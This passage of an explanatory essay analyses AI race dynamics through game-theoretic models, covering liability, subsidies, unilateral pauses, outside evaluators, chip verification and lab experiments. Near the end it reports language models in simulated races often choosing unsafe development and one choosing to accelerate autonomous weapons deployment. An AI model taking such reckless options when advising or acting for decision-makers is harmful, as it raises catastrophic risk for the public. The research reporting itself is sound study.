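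His assumptions also allow a rough estimate of how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. He treats the death rate as a constant 2.5 per cent a year. If the risk at launch is 20 per cent, safety research must lower it by more than about two percentage points during that year. But this death rate is too high for a short delay. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, a reduction of about half a percentage point is enough.

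If racing would bring AGI a year sooner and add less than this to the risk, two governments that cared only about how long their citizens lived would both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. In this situation, known as deadlock, a treaty to slow down would harm both sides even if they trusted each other completely. But if a year's delay could cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, as Gan assumes based on the AI Futures Project's figures, it would more than double people's life expectancy. Someone who shares Bostrom's values could therefore still favour restraint if they expected a year of safety research to reduce the risk enough.

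People also differ in how much risk they should accept. Bostrom points out that those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon, and Jones finds that people with low incomes should be more willing to take the risk. Two countries that agree about the danger might therefore face different pay-offs. In Jones's model, giving more weight to later generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90 per cent if AI also halves the death rate, because those generations would live longer too.

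### Losses that a developer does not count

These calculations compare everyone's gains with everyone's losses, but a developer has reason to consider only its own. Suppose a firm can earn an extra 5 by skipping a safety test, and skipping it raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cause worldwide losses of 3,000, so skipping the test adds 30 to the expected loss.

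A firm that bore the whole loss would compare a gain of 5 from skipping the test with an expected loss of 30, and would run the test. If a disaster destroyed the industry and harmed nobody else, three equal companies might each bear a third of the loss. Each would then compare 5 with 10 and still run the test. If most of the harm fell on the public and a firm bore only a hundredth of the loss, it would compare 5 with 0.3 and skip the test. It would still skip the test if doing so raised the chance of disaster by 16 percentage points.

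A share that small is quite possible, because a firm worth 30 cannot lose more than 30, however much damage it does. Its directors may also fear for their own lives or care about strangers, which would raise the loss they take into account. But even in a disaster that killed everyone, their own deaths would be a tiny part of the total loss.

A government has more reason for caution, since its own citizens would suffer, but it may still ignore foreigners. In the first example from Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that races against a cautious rival gains a reward of 16, while both countries lose 10, so the country races. It would hold back if it gave the other country's loss more than 60 per cent of the weight it gave its own, since the weighted losses would then total more than 16. Countries outside the race face the same danger, but they have no say in the decision and may get little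 of the reward.

### Liability, insurance and cheaper safety research

Liability law makes those who cause harm pay for it. If the firm in the example could pay the full 3,000, it would run the test. But it can pay at most the 30 it is worth, so under liability alone it still compares 5 with 0.3.

Compulsory insurance could do better, because if an insurer charged the firm an extra 30 for skipping the test, the firm would face the whole expected loss before any accident happened. The premium would have to depend on the firm's precautions, since a flat charge would not reward care. Insurers could do this most easily for limited accidents that they understand. No insurer could pay for human extinction, and experts disagree so much about its likelihood that insurers would struggle to set a price.

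Tan argues that liability for limited accidents can also reduce the risk of extinction. A developer can't tell in advance how much harm a misaligned system would do, and the same failure of alignment could cause either a limited accident or extinction. Precautions that a firm takes to avoid a lawsuit therefore make extinction less likely too. This works only for firms that the courts can reach, which may not include foreign rivals.

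A government could also make precautions cheaper. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager model competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. They find that when the competitors are alike, a higher price for computing power promotes safety only if using more computing power raises performance faster than it raises safety. In that case, a general subsidy for computing power would make the race more dangerous.

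A discount on computing power used only for safety work avoids this problem, because it makes safety cheaper without making speed cheaper. But a fixed grant might achieve nothing. A company that already planned to use 5 units of computing power on safety could use 5 free units for that work and spend its own 5 on making its models more capable. The subsidy must therefore reward safety work beyond what the company would have done anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that is.

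### Why safer technology can speed up the race

When racing becomes less dangerous, rivals have less reason to hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines how this affects competition between states. The stag hunt from Abraham and colleagues' model, in which the danger of racing takes 25 off each country's pay-off, shows the effect. Two countries that trust each other hold back and get 60 each. If a discovery then cuts the danger from 25 to 10, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other country does, so both race and end up worse off, with 50 each. If they had distrusted each other and already been racing, the discovery would have raised their pay-offs from 35 to 50.

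The companies in Gan's model also speed up when safety research improves, though most of the gain in safety remains. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they raise the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tests, the extra speed cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain in safety.

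Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every company in his model must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, they all put the rest into making AI more capable and leave none for customers. The chance of disaster falls to 54 per cent, but it would fall to 4 per cent if there were also a common rule on speed.

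## Whether a rival's restraint can be seen and answered

In a stag hunt, a country or company holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. Most of the calculations so far treat that expectation as a fixed number. Real rivals watch each other and change course, so restraint also depends on how soon each side would find out that the other had cheated and whether it could still respond in time.

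### A race that repeats until somebody wins

Abraham and colleagues extend their one-shot game to a series of rounds. In each round, two countries choose between racing and restraint, and AGI arrives with probability q. If it does, they receive the pay-offs of the one-shot game and the game ends. If it doesn't, each gets an interim return from that round's ordinary progress, and they choose again.

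Suppose both countries hold back until one of them races, after which both race for good. Let R be the reward for speed in the one-shot game. Let the interim return be u for each country if both hold back, v for each if both race, and z for a country that races alone. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

c + ((1 − q)/q)(u − v) > qR + (1 − q)(z − v)

The left side is what a country gives up by cheating. Cheating brings on the shared loss c and lowers the interim return from u to v. The fraction (1 − q)/q is the expected number of rounds before AGI. The right side is what the country gains. It collects the reward for speed only if AGI arrives in the one round when it races alone. Otherwise it gets a single round of the lone racer's return.

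Take the prisoner's dilemma from the one-shot game, where R is 16 and c is 10, and suppose that u is 3, v is 2 and z is 5. If each country had to choose one course for the whole race, it would do better to race at any value of q. But when countries can retaliate and the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, a country that cheats gains only 4.3 and loses 19, so both hold back. Restraint fails once the chance of AGI in a round exceeds about 59 per cent, because the country that cheats will probably have won before its rival can retaliate.

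All this assumes that each country discovers cheating after one round. The table shows what a country can expect if its rival takes longer to notice.

| Chance of AGI in each round | Both always hold back | Cheats, rival responds after one round | Cheats, rival responds after three rounds | Longest delay that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 72.3 | 79.7 | Five rounds |
| 30% | 67 | 61.6 | 69.8 | Two rounds |
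| 50% | 63 | 61.5 | 68.6 | One round |
| 70% | 61.3 | 63.0 | 67.7 | None |

Inspections that are fast enough while AGI is far away may therefore be too slow when it is near. Restraint can also break down earlier if both countries can see the dangerous phase coming. Suppose the chance of AGI is 10 per cent a round now but will jump to 70 per cent on a known date, and both expect to race from then on. In the last round before the jump, neither can deter the other by threatening to race later, and a country gains 2.4 by racing at once. Both therefore race in that round too, which removes the threat from the round before it, and so on back to the start. Abraham and colleagues point out that restraint unravels in the same way whenever a prisoner's dilemma has a known last round.

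This difficulty doesn't arise in their own model, which keeps the chance of AGI constant. A larger shared danger would also remove it. If c were 25, neither country would gain by racing alone for a round, even if AGI were certain to arrive in that round.

### Seeing how close a rival is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In the earlier example, where neither team knew its own capability or its rival's, both chose a safety level of 0.5 and half of all races ended in disaster. If both teams can see both capabilities before they choose, the weaker team drops its precautions to have a chance of winning, and the stronger team can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is one-third, so two-thirds of races end in disaster.

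The effect is larger when capability matters more. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, teams that know nothing about any team's capability choose complete safety, whereas teams that know every team's capability cause a disaster 42 per cent of the time, because some of them find that they are nearly equal.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager revisited this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They find that rivals who learn they are far apart can be more careful, while rivals who learn they are close take less care. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. When the race is highly decisive, making capabilities public is more dangerous than letting each side know only its own; otherwise it is safer.

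In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin, but disclosure still sometimes helps. A leader that knows it is more than 0.5 ahead chooses more safety than it would if it didn't know its lead, though leads that large occur in only a quarter of races. The leading AI companies were nearly tied in late 2026, so publishing exactly how they compare could make them less careful if they also believe that a small lead will decide the race.

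### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each firm learns of the other's stop after a random delay and can then respond. If the delay tends to be long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. A firm that stopped would lose customers for a long time before its rival found out and stopped too, so neither stops first, and disaster is then certain.

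If each firm can learn quickly enough that the other has stopped, both eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer to stop second, so each may continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. This takes the frontier past the point where it would have stopped if detection were instant. Under an extra condition on pay-offs, the upper limit on the average overshoot is proportional to the average detection delay, so halving the delay halves the limit.

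Fudenberg and Koh then add doubt about the rival's character. Each firm thinks that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. They study a case where the danger is already high enough that each firm would rather stop if its rival did, and find that the result depends on trust, meaning the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational:

- When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
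- When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria.
- When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The probability falls roughly with the square of the odds that each gives to the other being rational.

Better monitoring can at first do harm when trust is at an intermediate level. To see why, suppose a firm's profit grows by 10 per cent a year if it alone advances and shrinks by 10 per cent a year if only its rival does. The hazard is 12 per cent a year while either firm advances, and the firm discounts future profit at 5 per cent a year. Both firms are supposed to stop today, but the firm could instead carry on until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

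If the rival does stop, a firm that waits for confirmation before stopping faces needless danger in the meantime. It loses the equivalent of 0.37 years of current profit if confirmation takes a year on average, but only 0.10 years if it takes three months. If the rival never stops, a firm that stops ends up 2.2 years' profit worse off than one that carries on. With slow monitoring, the firm therefore stops at once if it is at least 85 per cent sure that its rival will stop too. With fast monitoring, it must be 96 per cent sure, because it loses less by waiting. Faster monitoring can therefore lead two firms that are each 90 per cent sure of the other's restraint to wait for each other, when they would have stopped at once under slow monitoring.

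Fudenberg and Koh find that even faster detection can restore early stopping. A firm that stops then knows that a rational rival will see it and follow almost at once, so stopping first is no longer very risky. A government that improves monitoring only partway may delay stopping without getting this benefit.

Companies can also hide progress by keeping their best models for internal use. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can speed up and slow down at will, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a new capability only after a fixed lag. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive. If both firms have agreed to advance at half speed and one secretly goes at full speed, a six-month lag gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a secret model earns nothing until the lag is over, which makes cheating look less profitable than it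 may be, since a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. They further assume that the model endangers nobody during the lag, which leaves out accidents inside the company.

Two differences explain most of the disagreement between these models. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, so they can use that information to judge how much safety to give up, but they cannot punish or reward anyone. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also see each other's capabilities, but there this helps restraint because a firm that speeds up can expect its rivals to respond.

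A firm deciding whether to stop needs to know only that its rival has stopped, not how the rival's models score on benchmarks. An inspector could confirm that a company had halted training without revealing how good its best model was. It would be harder to confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed speed without revealing its capability, because the obvious way to measure speed is to measure capability at two different times.

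### When one company slows down alone

In Gan's model, if a company slows down without an agreement, its rivals may match only part of the slowdown. Their response depends on how much of the industry's value goes to the winner.

The condition follows from the pay-offs he uses. When one of N companies drops back, each rival's chance w of winning the prize rises. A rival's reward for arriving a month sooner, as a proportion of what it already expects, is kpw(1 − w)/((1 − p)/N + pw), where p is again the prize's share of the industry's value and k measures how strongly speed improves the odds. Rivals slow down if this proportion falls as w rises. The rise in w gives them more to lose from a disaster, which makes them more careful, but they are also in a closer contest with each other, which makes a month's lead worth more.

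When companies start level and one slows down slightly, the first effect is stronger only if p is above (N − 2)/(N − 1). With two companies this is always true. With three, the prize must make up more than half of the industry's value, and with four, more than two-thirds. The others are therefore less likely to follow one company's slowdown when the industry is crowded or the first prize is modest, although a modest prize makes every company slower to begin with.

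Gan sets p at exactly one half, so a slight slowdown by one of his three companies brings almost no response from the others. A drastic slowdown has more effect. By a rough calculation from his equations, if one company adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to about 35 per cent and take 20 months instead of 18. The chance of disaster falls from 75 to about 57 per cent, mostly because the cautious company's own research no longer adds much danger. The rivals' response accounts for only about four percentage points of the fall. The same rule would reduce the danger far more if it bound all three companies.

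### The dispute over pausing first

In late 2026, the question became a public argument among people who mostly agree that AI is dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander started it with the essay *Against SURA*, using a name he coined for a position he opposes, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander applies the name to the view that companies, employees and countries worried about alignment must stop even if they expect others to carry on.

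Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He also thinks that in many of the futures where humanity survives, the most careful companies stayed in the race. Under this approach, which he calls Plan C, those companies get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to make their systems safe, and release them "at the last possible moment" before less careful rivals catch up. Nobody could carry out Plan C if the careful companies had already stopped.

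In the terms used here, Alexander regards holding back alone as the worst outcome, and he doubts that it would lead anyone else to hold back. His argument depends on the careful companies really being more careful, and on their lead lasting long enough to be useful. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026), the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C amounts to an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who see themselves as the good side speed up to stay ahead of the bad side. Tan's saviour premium describes the same danger, since several companies can each believe they are the good side.

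The AI safety researcher Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments too, then resume if nobody followed. It would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, so it would not give up its place in the race. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

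In the stag hunt with a shared loss of 25, a country needs much less confidence in its rival if it holds back only for a limited time. If it holds back for the whole race while its rival races, it loses 16, so it needs to be 64 per cent sure of its rival. If the race takes 20 months, the country pauses for only one, and the loss is proportional to the time, a failed attempt loses 0.8. A successful one raises each side's pay-off from 35 to 60, so the attempt is worth making if there is even a 3 per cent chance that the rival will join the pause and keep to it.

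A month's pause works only if the game is a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival that knew the pause would soon end would use the month to get ahead. A month may also be too short for a rival's directors to decide anything, or for anyone to check whether they have kept their word.

A company could instead promise to pause if its competitors do. This looks less risky than pausing first, since the company gives up nothing until the others have moved. But Irving points out that such a promise is not necessarily easier to obtain. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, which companies seldom do. A company that pauses first controls its own decision, although it still has to judge later whether the others have followed.

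The two sides have since moved closer, or perhaps were never as far apart as their titles suggested. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. He accepted that they might fail to arrange one. Mowshowitz also thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look, and expects that reasonable forms of one-sided pausing would on balance help even Plan C. Irving and Alexander still disagree, mainly about how likely a company's pause is to lead others to pause.

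### The competitor outside the bargain

A pause among American companies does not bind Chinese ones. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the full danger follows as soon as anyone races, so if a third competitor is sure to race, the other two gain no safety by holding back. An outsider also makes it harder for the two that agreed to hold back to deter each other from cheating, because it might finish first and end the race before either could punish the other.

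An outsider that is far behind is less of a problem, because the others can pause for as long as their lead lasts. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In explaining why, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If every American company paused for six weeks and Chinese companies did not slow down, the pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. The true loss should be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models and would have fewer new ones to copy.

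Whether that is enough depends on how long safety research takes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This plan applies Irving's conditional pause to a country. Such a pause is riskier for a country than for a company, because nobody knows how long the negotiations would take and the lead would shrink during them.

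*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes opponents of a pause for repeatedly answering proposals for a mutual pause with objections to a one-sided one. Its supporter of a pause does take seriously the worries that China might refuse to agree, or might agree and then cheat in secret, which is a problem of inspection.

### How far anyone can check

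Outside evaluators began working inside the leading American companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

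METR now has people in both companies, which is close to what restraint requires in the models. One organisation could in principle confirm to each company that the other had stopped or slowed, without passing on any research. But a company needs to hear about a rival's cheating quickly to answer it, and a delay in publication rewards cheating. Both arrangements are also voluntary, so a company that meant to race could end its own. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require evaluators with this kind of access, along with a speed limit.

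Governments are unlikely to let a rival's evaluators work inside their best companies, so most proposals for checking an agreement between states focus on computing power. Advanced chips come from few factories, and large data centres are hard to hide. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) divides the methods into those a country can use alone and those that need the other side's cooperation. A country acting alone can look for data centres in satellite images, track chip sales and electricity use, and listen to whistleblowers. With cooperation, it could also send inspectors or rely on devices in the chips that report the chips' location.

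Finding the chips is easier than knowing what they are being used for. The pause in Alexander's dialogue would stop the training of new models but allow people to keep using existing ones, and the same chips can do both. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to distinguish the two uses. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check snapshots from a sample of chips against the record. A developer that had trained a forbidden model would have to explain snapshots that matched no declared run.

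Such a system has to be thorough, because even a small hidden stock of chips allows disproportionately fast progress. In Gan's model, the pace of progress at a given level of capability rises with the square root of computing power. A country that hid 5 per cent of its chips and used them all for research could still advance at 22 per cent of the pace its full stock would allow. If inspectors took a year to find them, the country would have made nearly three months of full-speed progress while its rival made none.

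Much of this technology still needs work. In a 2026 open letter about slowing AI development, more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for doing so.

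## How people and language models choose in race experiments

In most of the models so far, players know the pay-offs and choose their best reply. Company directors and ministers may instead misjudge the odds, copy their rivals or act out of fear. Nobody can run experiments on them, so researchers have watched paid volunteers, language models and policy specialists compete in invented races.

### A race between imitators

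The most direct of these experiments is based on a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers each need a certain number of steps to reach a breakthrough. In every round they share the income from their current products, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is p if the developer is unsafe throughout, and proportionally less if it is unsafe only some of the time.

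Each player follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then repeating the rival's previous move. The players belong to a simulated population and occasionally switch to the strategy of someone who is doing better, rather than calculating which strategy is best.

In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way. Han and colleagues count pay-offs per unit of time, so a fast developer also gains by getting the prize sooner. If the prize is worth 1, two safe players get 1/2 each and two unsafe players get s(1 − p)/2 each. When an unsafe player meets a safe one, the unsafe player gets s(1 − p) and the safe player gets nothing. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent when s is 1.5.

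But safe play becomes common only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. Above that level, a developer earns more by being safe even if its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the population ends up unsafe, although everybody would earn more if all were safe. The game is a deadlock below 33 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma from 33 to 67 per cent, and a stag hunt above that. Conditional safety changes little, because the lead an unsafe rival gains in the first round is enough to win. Extra developers make the problem worse, since one unsafe developer can beat any number of safe ones.

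The problem reverses in a long race, where most of the money comes from the rounds themselves. A conditionally safe player loses almost nothing to an unsafe one, because it also plays unsafe from the second round on. Cautious play therefore spreads, even at moderate risks where everybody would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should then encourage risk-taking. However, they count only the developers' own pay-offs, so their advice ignores the harm a setback might do to anybody else.

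### What 338 people did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of this game as companies competing for "technological supremacy", each against an anonymous partner. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people, 44 per cent of them South African.

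A safe choice moves the company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. In each round, two safe players earn 1 each and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, and in a tie each player gets 50. A winner may then lose everything, including the prize, to a setback. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

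Each round on its own is a deadlock, meaning that both players do better if both play unsafe than if both play safe. But the risk accumulates, so over the whole race both do better playing safe once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent.

The table gives the expected pay-offs of players who stick to one choice throughout, and the share of unsafe choices that people actually made.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Game | Unsafe choices |
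|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

None of the groups faced a prisoner's dilemma in this sense, which would have required a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 per cent. But people could switch between safe and unsafe choices from round to round, which makes restraint harder to sustain than it appears from the table. A player who is unsafe only in the first round, against a rival who is always safe, wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the player's chance of a setback is only about 12 per cent, so the expected pay-off is about 97 instead of 59.

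Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but the two groups differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. They then added the 10 per cent group, whose members played unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a difference that only just passes the usual statistical test. People who had preferred riskier gambles in a task beforehand were no more likely to play unsafe.

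*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Domingos and Han's simulated population with players who reliably copied success. It found unsafe play of 99 per cent at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. Real people's unsafe play barely changed with the risk, even though a winner in the highest-risk group who was unsafe as often as its average member had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. To make their simulation match the human results, Domingos and Han had to assume that players imitate success only weakly and often try strategies at random.

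### Following a rival, and falling behind

People responded more clearly to each other than to the risk. After a safe move, a player's odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. At that ratio, someone who would otherwise play unsafe half the time would do so about 65 per cent of the time. The association is about half as strong, and narrowly misses statistical significance, in the kind of analysis that Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. People who started unsafe also tended to play unsafe later, but this result is weak too.

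The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead, so those behind took more risks. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out people's first choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. This may only be because people who prefer to play unsafe get ahead by doing so. Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

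The rules also favour risk-taking by the player behind, because only a winner can suffer a setback. A losing player therefore risks nothing by being unsafe, unless they catch up. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player can earn more by losing on purpose. A player who starts safe and then copies a rival who is always unsafe stays half a step behind, wins no prize and keeps 16.6 on average. Matching the rival from the start would bring only 6.8.

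A careful player in this game keeps its earnings even if its rival's haste ends in disaster, so the experiment does not test the models in which an AI disaster strikes everyone. Testing those would require a game in which one player's unsafe choices could destroy both players' earnings, and the earnings would have to be large enough for the loss to matter. The stakes here were small, as the prize of 100 was worth £2. The finding that people match a rival's recklessness is more likely to apply to real competitors than any of the percentages, because it does not depend on how much the players feared losing £2.

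### Laboratory patent races

Economists have been running experiments on races without any danger for longer, mostly to test theories of how leaders and followers behave. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which the firm ahead should invest more. Leaders in the experiment did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and followers did not give up as the gap grew.

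Later results fit the theory better. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played 470 races in a Montreal laboratory. In each round, a player could invest nothing, pay 0.2 units of the experiment's currency for 1 point, or pay 0.8 units for 2 points. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units, worth five Canadian dollars. If both players invested, each gained an extra point, to represent firms learning from each other's research. In theory, players who are level should both pay for 2 points. If one is at least two points ahead, the follower should quit and the leader should slow down to 1 point.

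On average, players who were level invested about 1.7, leaders about 1.5 and followers about 0.9. The order was as predicted, but followers kept investing when they should have quit, and leaders invested more than they needed to. Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time, so much of the followers' money was wasted. Players also invested more after a round with a spillover. Kassab and Xie take this as a sign that outside knowledge encourages research. But a spillover happens only when both players invest, so the increase may partly reflect players who were already investing and carried on.

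Falling behind made people ease off in Montreal, but it may have made them more reckless in Domingos and Han's game. The pay-offs can explain the difference. In a patent race, catching up costs money that the follower will probably lose. In the AI game, the fast choice also earns more in every round, and its only drawback is a setback that a losing player cannot suffer. A company that falls behind in AI could face both pressures. It may struggle to pay for more data centres, but skipping a month of tests saves money, so it might cut both its spending and its precautions.

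An earlier experiment by Silipo (2005), which Kassab and Xie summarise, bears more directly on restraint because its players could choose to do their research together. They were more likely to co-operate if they started level, but those partnerships broke up as players neared the finish. This matches the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, where restraint fails once AGI is likely to arrive before a rival can retaliate.

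### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave Domingos and Han's game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, several of them small and cheap, and had each play against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the 56 per cent for people. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The models also reacted differently to the risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices in whole races for the five models whose results Pham and colleagues break down by risk.

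| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk. A player who had worked out the pay-offs and trusted its rival would do the same, because two players do better by both choosing the unsafe option only when the risk is lowest. The other models played very differently from this, and none matched the variety of human play. A computer analysis sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while nearly all of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

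A few words in the prompt could greatly change how a model played. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as risk-loving rather than risk-averse, unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's average therefore reflects the particular prompt as much as the model.

It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and got expected pay-offs right 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but if a model has lost track of the race, an unsafe choice is weak evidence that it is willing to take risks.

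### Race scenarios in GT-HarmBench

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in more lifelike situations. GPT-5.1 turned risks from an MIT catalogue into 1,535 short stories, each based on one of six two-player games. In one story, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

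Overall, the models picked the action best for the two sides together 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 77 per cent in games of chicken, 57 per cent in stag hunts and 47 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas. In prisoner's dilemmas, it ranged from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Cobben and colleagues assume that races for more capable AI are prisoner's dilemmas, so their results cannot show which game the real competition is.

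Some models co-operated less in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, even though co-operation can be a best reply only in the stag hunt. GPT-5.2 co-operated 31 per cent of the time in stag hunts and 59 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas. The wording of a story apparently affected its choices more than the structure of the pay-offs did. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, the models made the selfish choice 91 per cent of the time. Adding numbers to the stories also made most models more selfish. An official who attaches a pay-off matrix when asking a model for advice might therefore get a more aggressive answer.

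Cobben and colleagues then told six models that an institution was available to help. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, the most of any institution they tried. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points overall and made outcomes worse in the game of chicken. Models often drove straight on when they predicted that the other side would swerve, and because both sides did this, crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent. The models relied on the prompt's assurance that the mediator was honest, though, and for two rival governments most of the difficulty is finding a mediator they would both trust.

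### Role-play with specialists

Players in all these experiments choose from a short menu, whereas players of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of very advanced AI, invent their own moves. Teams usually play two states and two technology companies. In each turn, every team decides how to spend its research budget and takes up to two policy actions, which it may keep secret. A facilitator then rules on what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 of the games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

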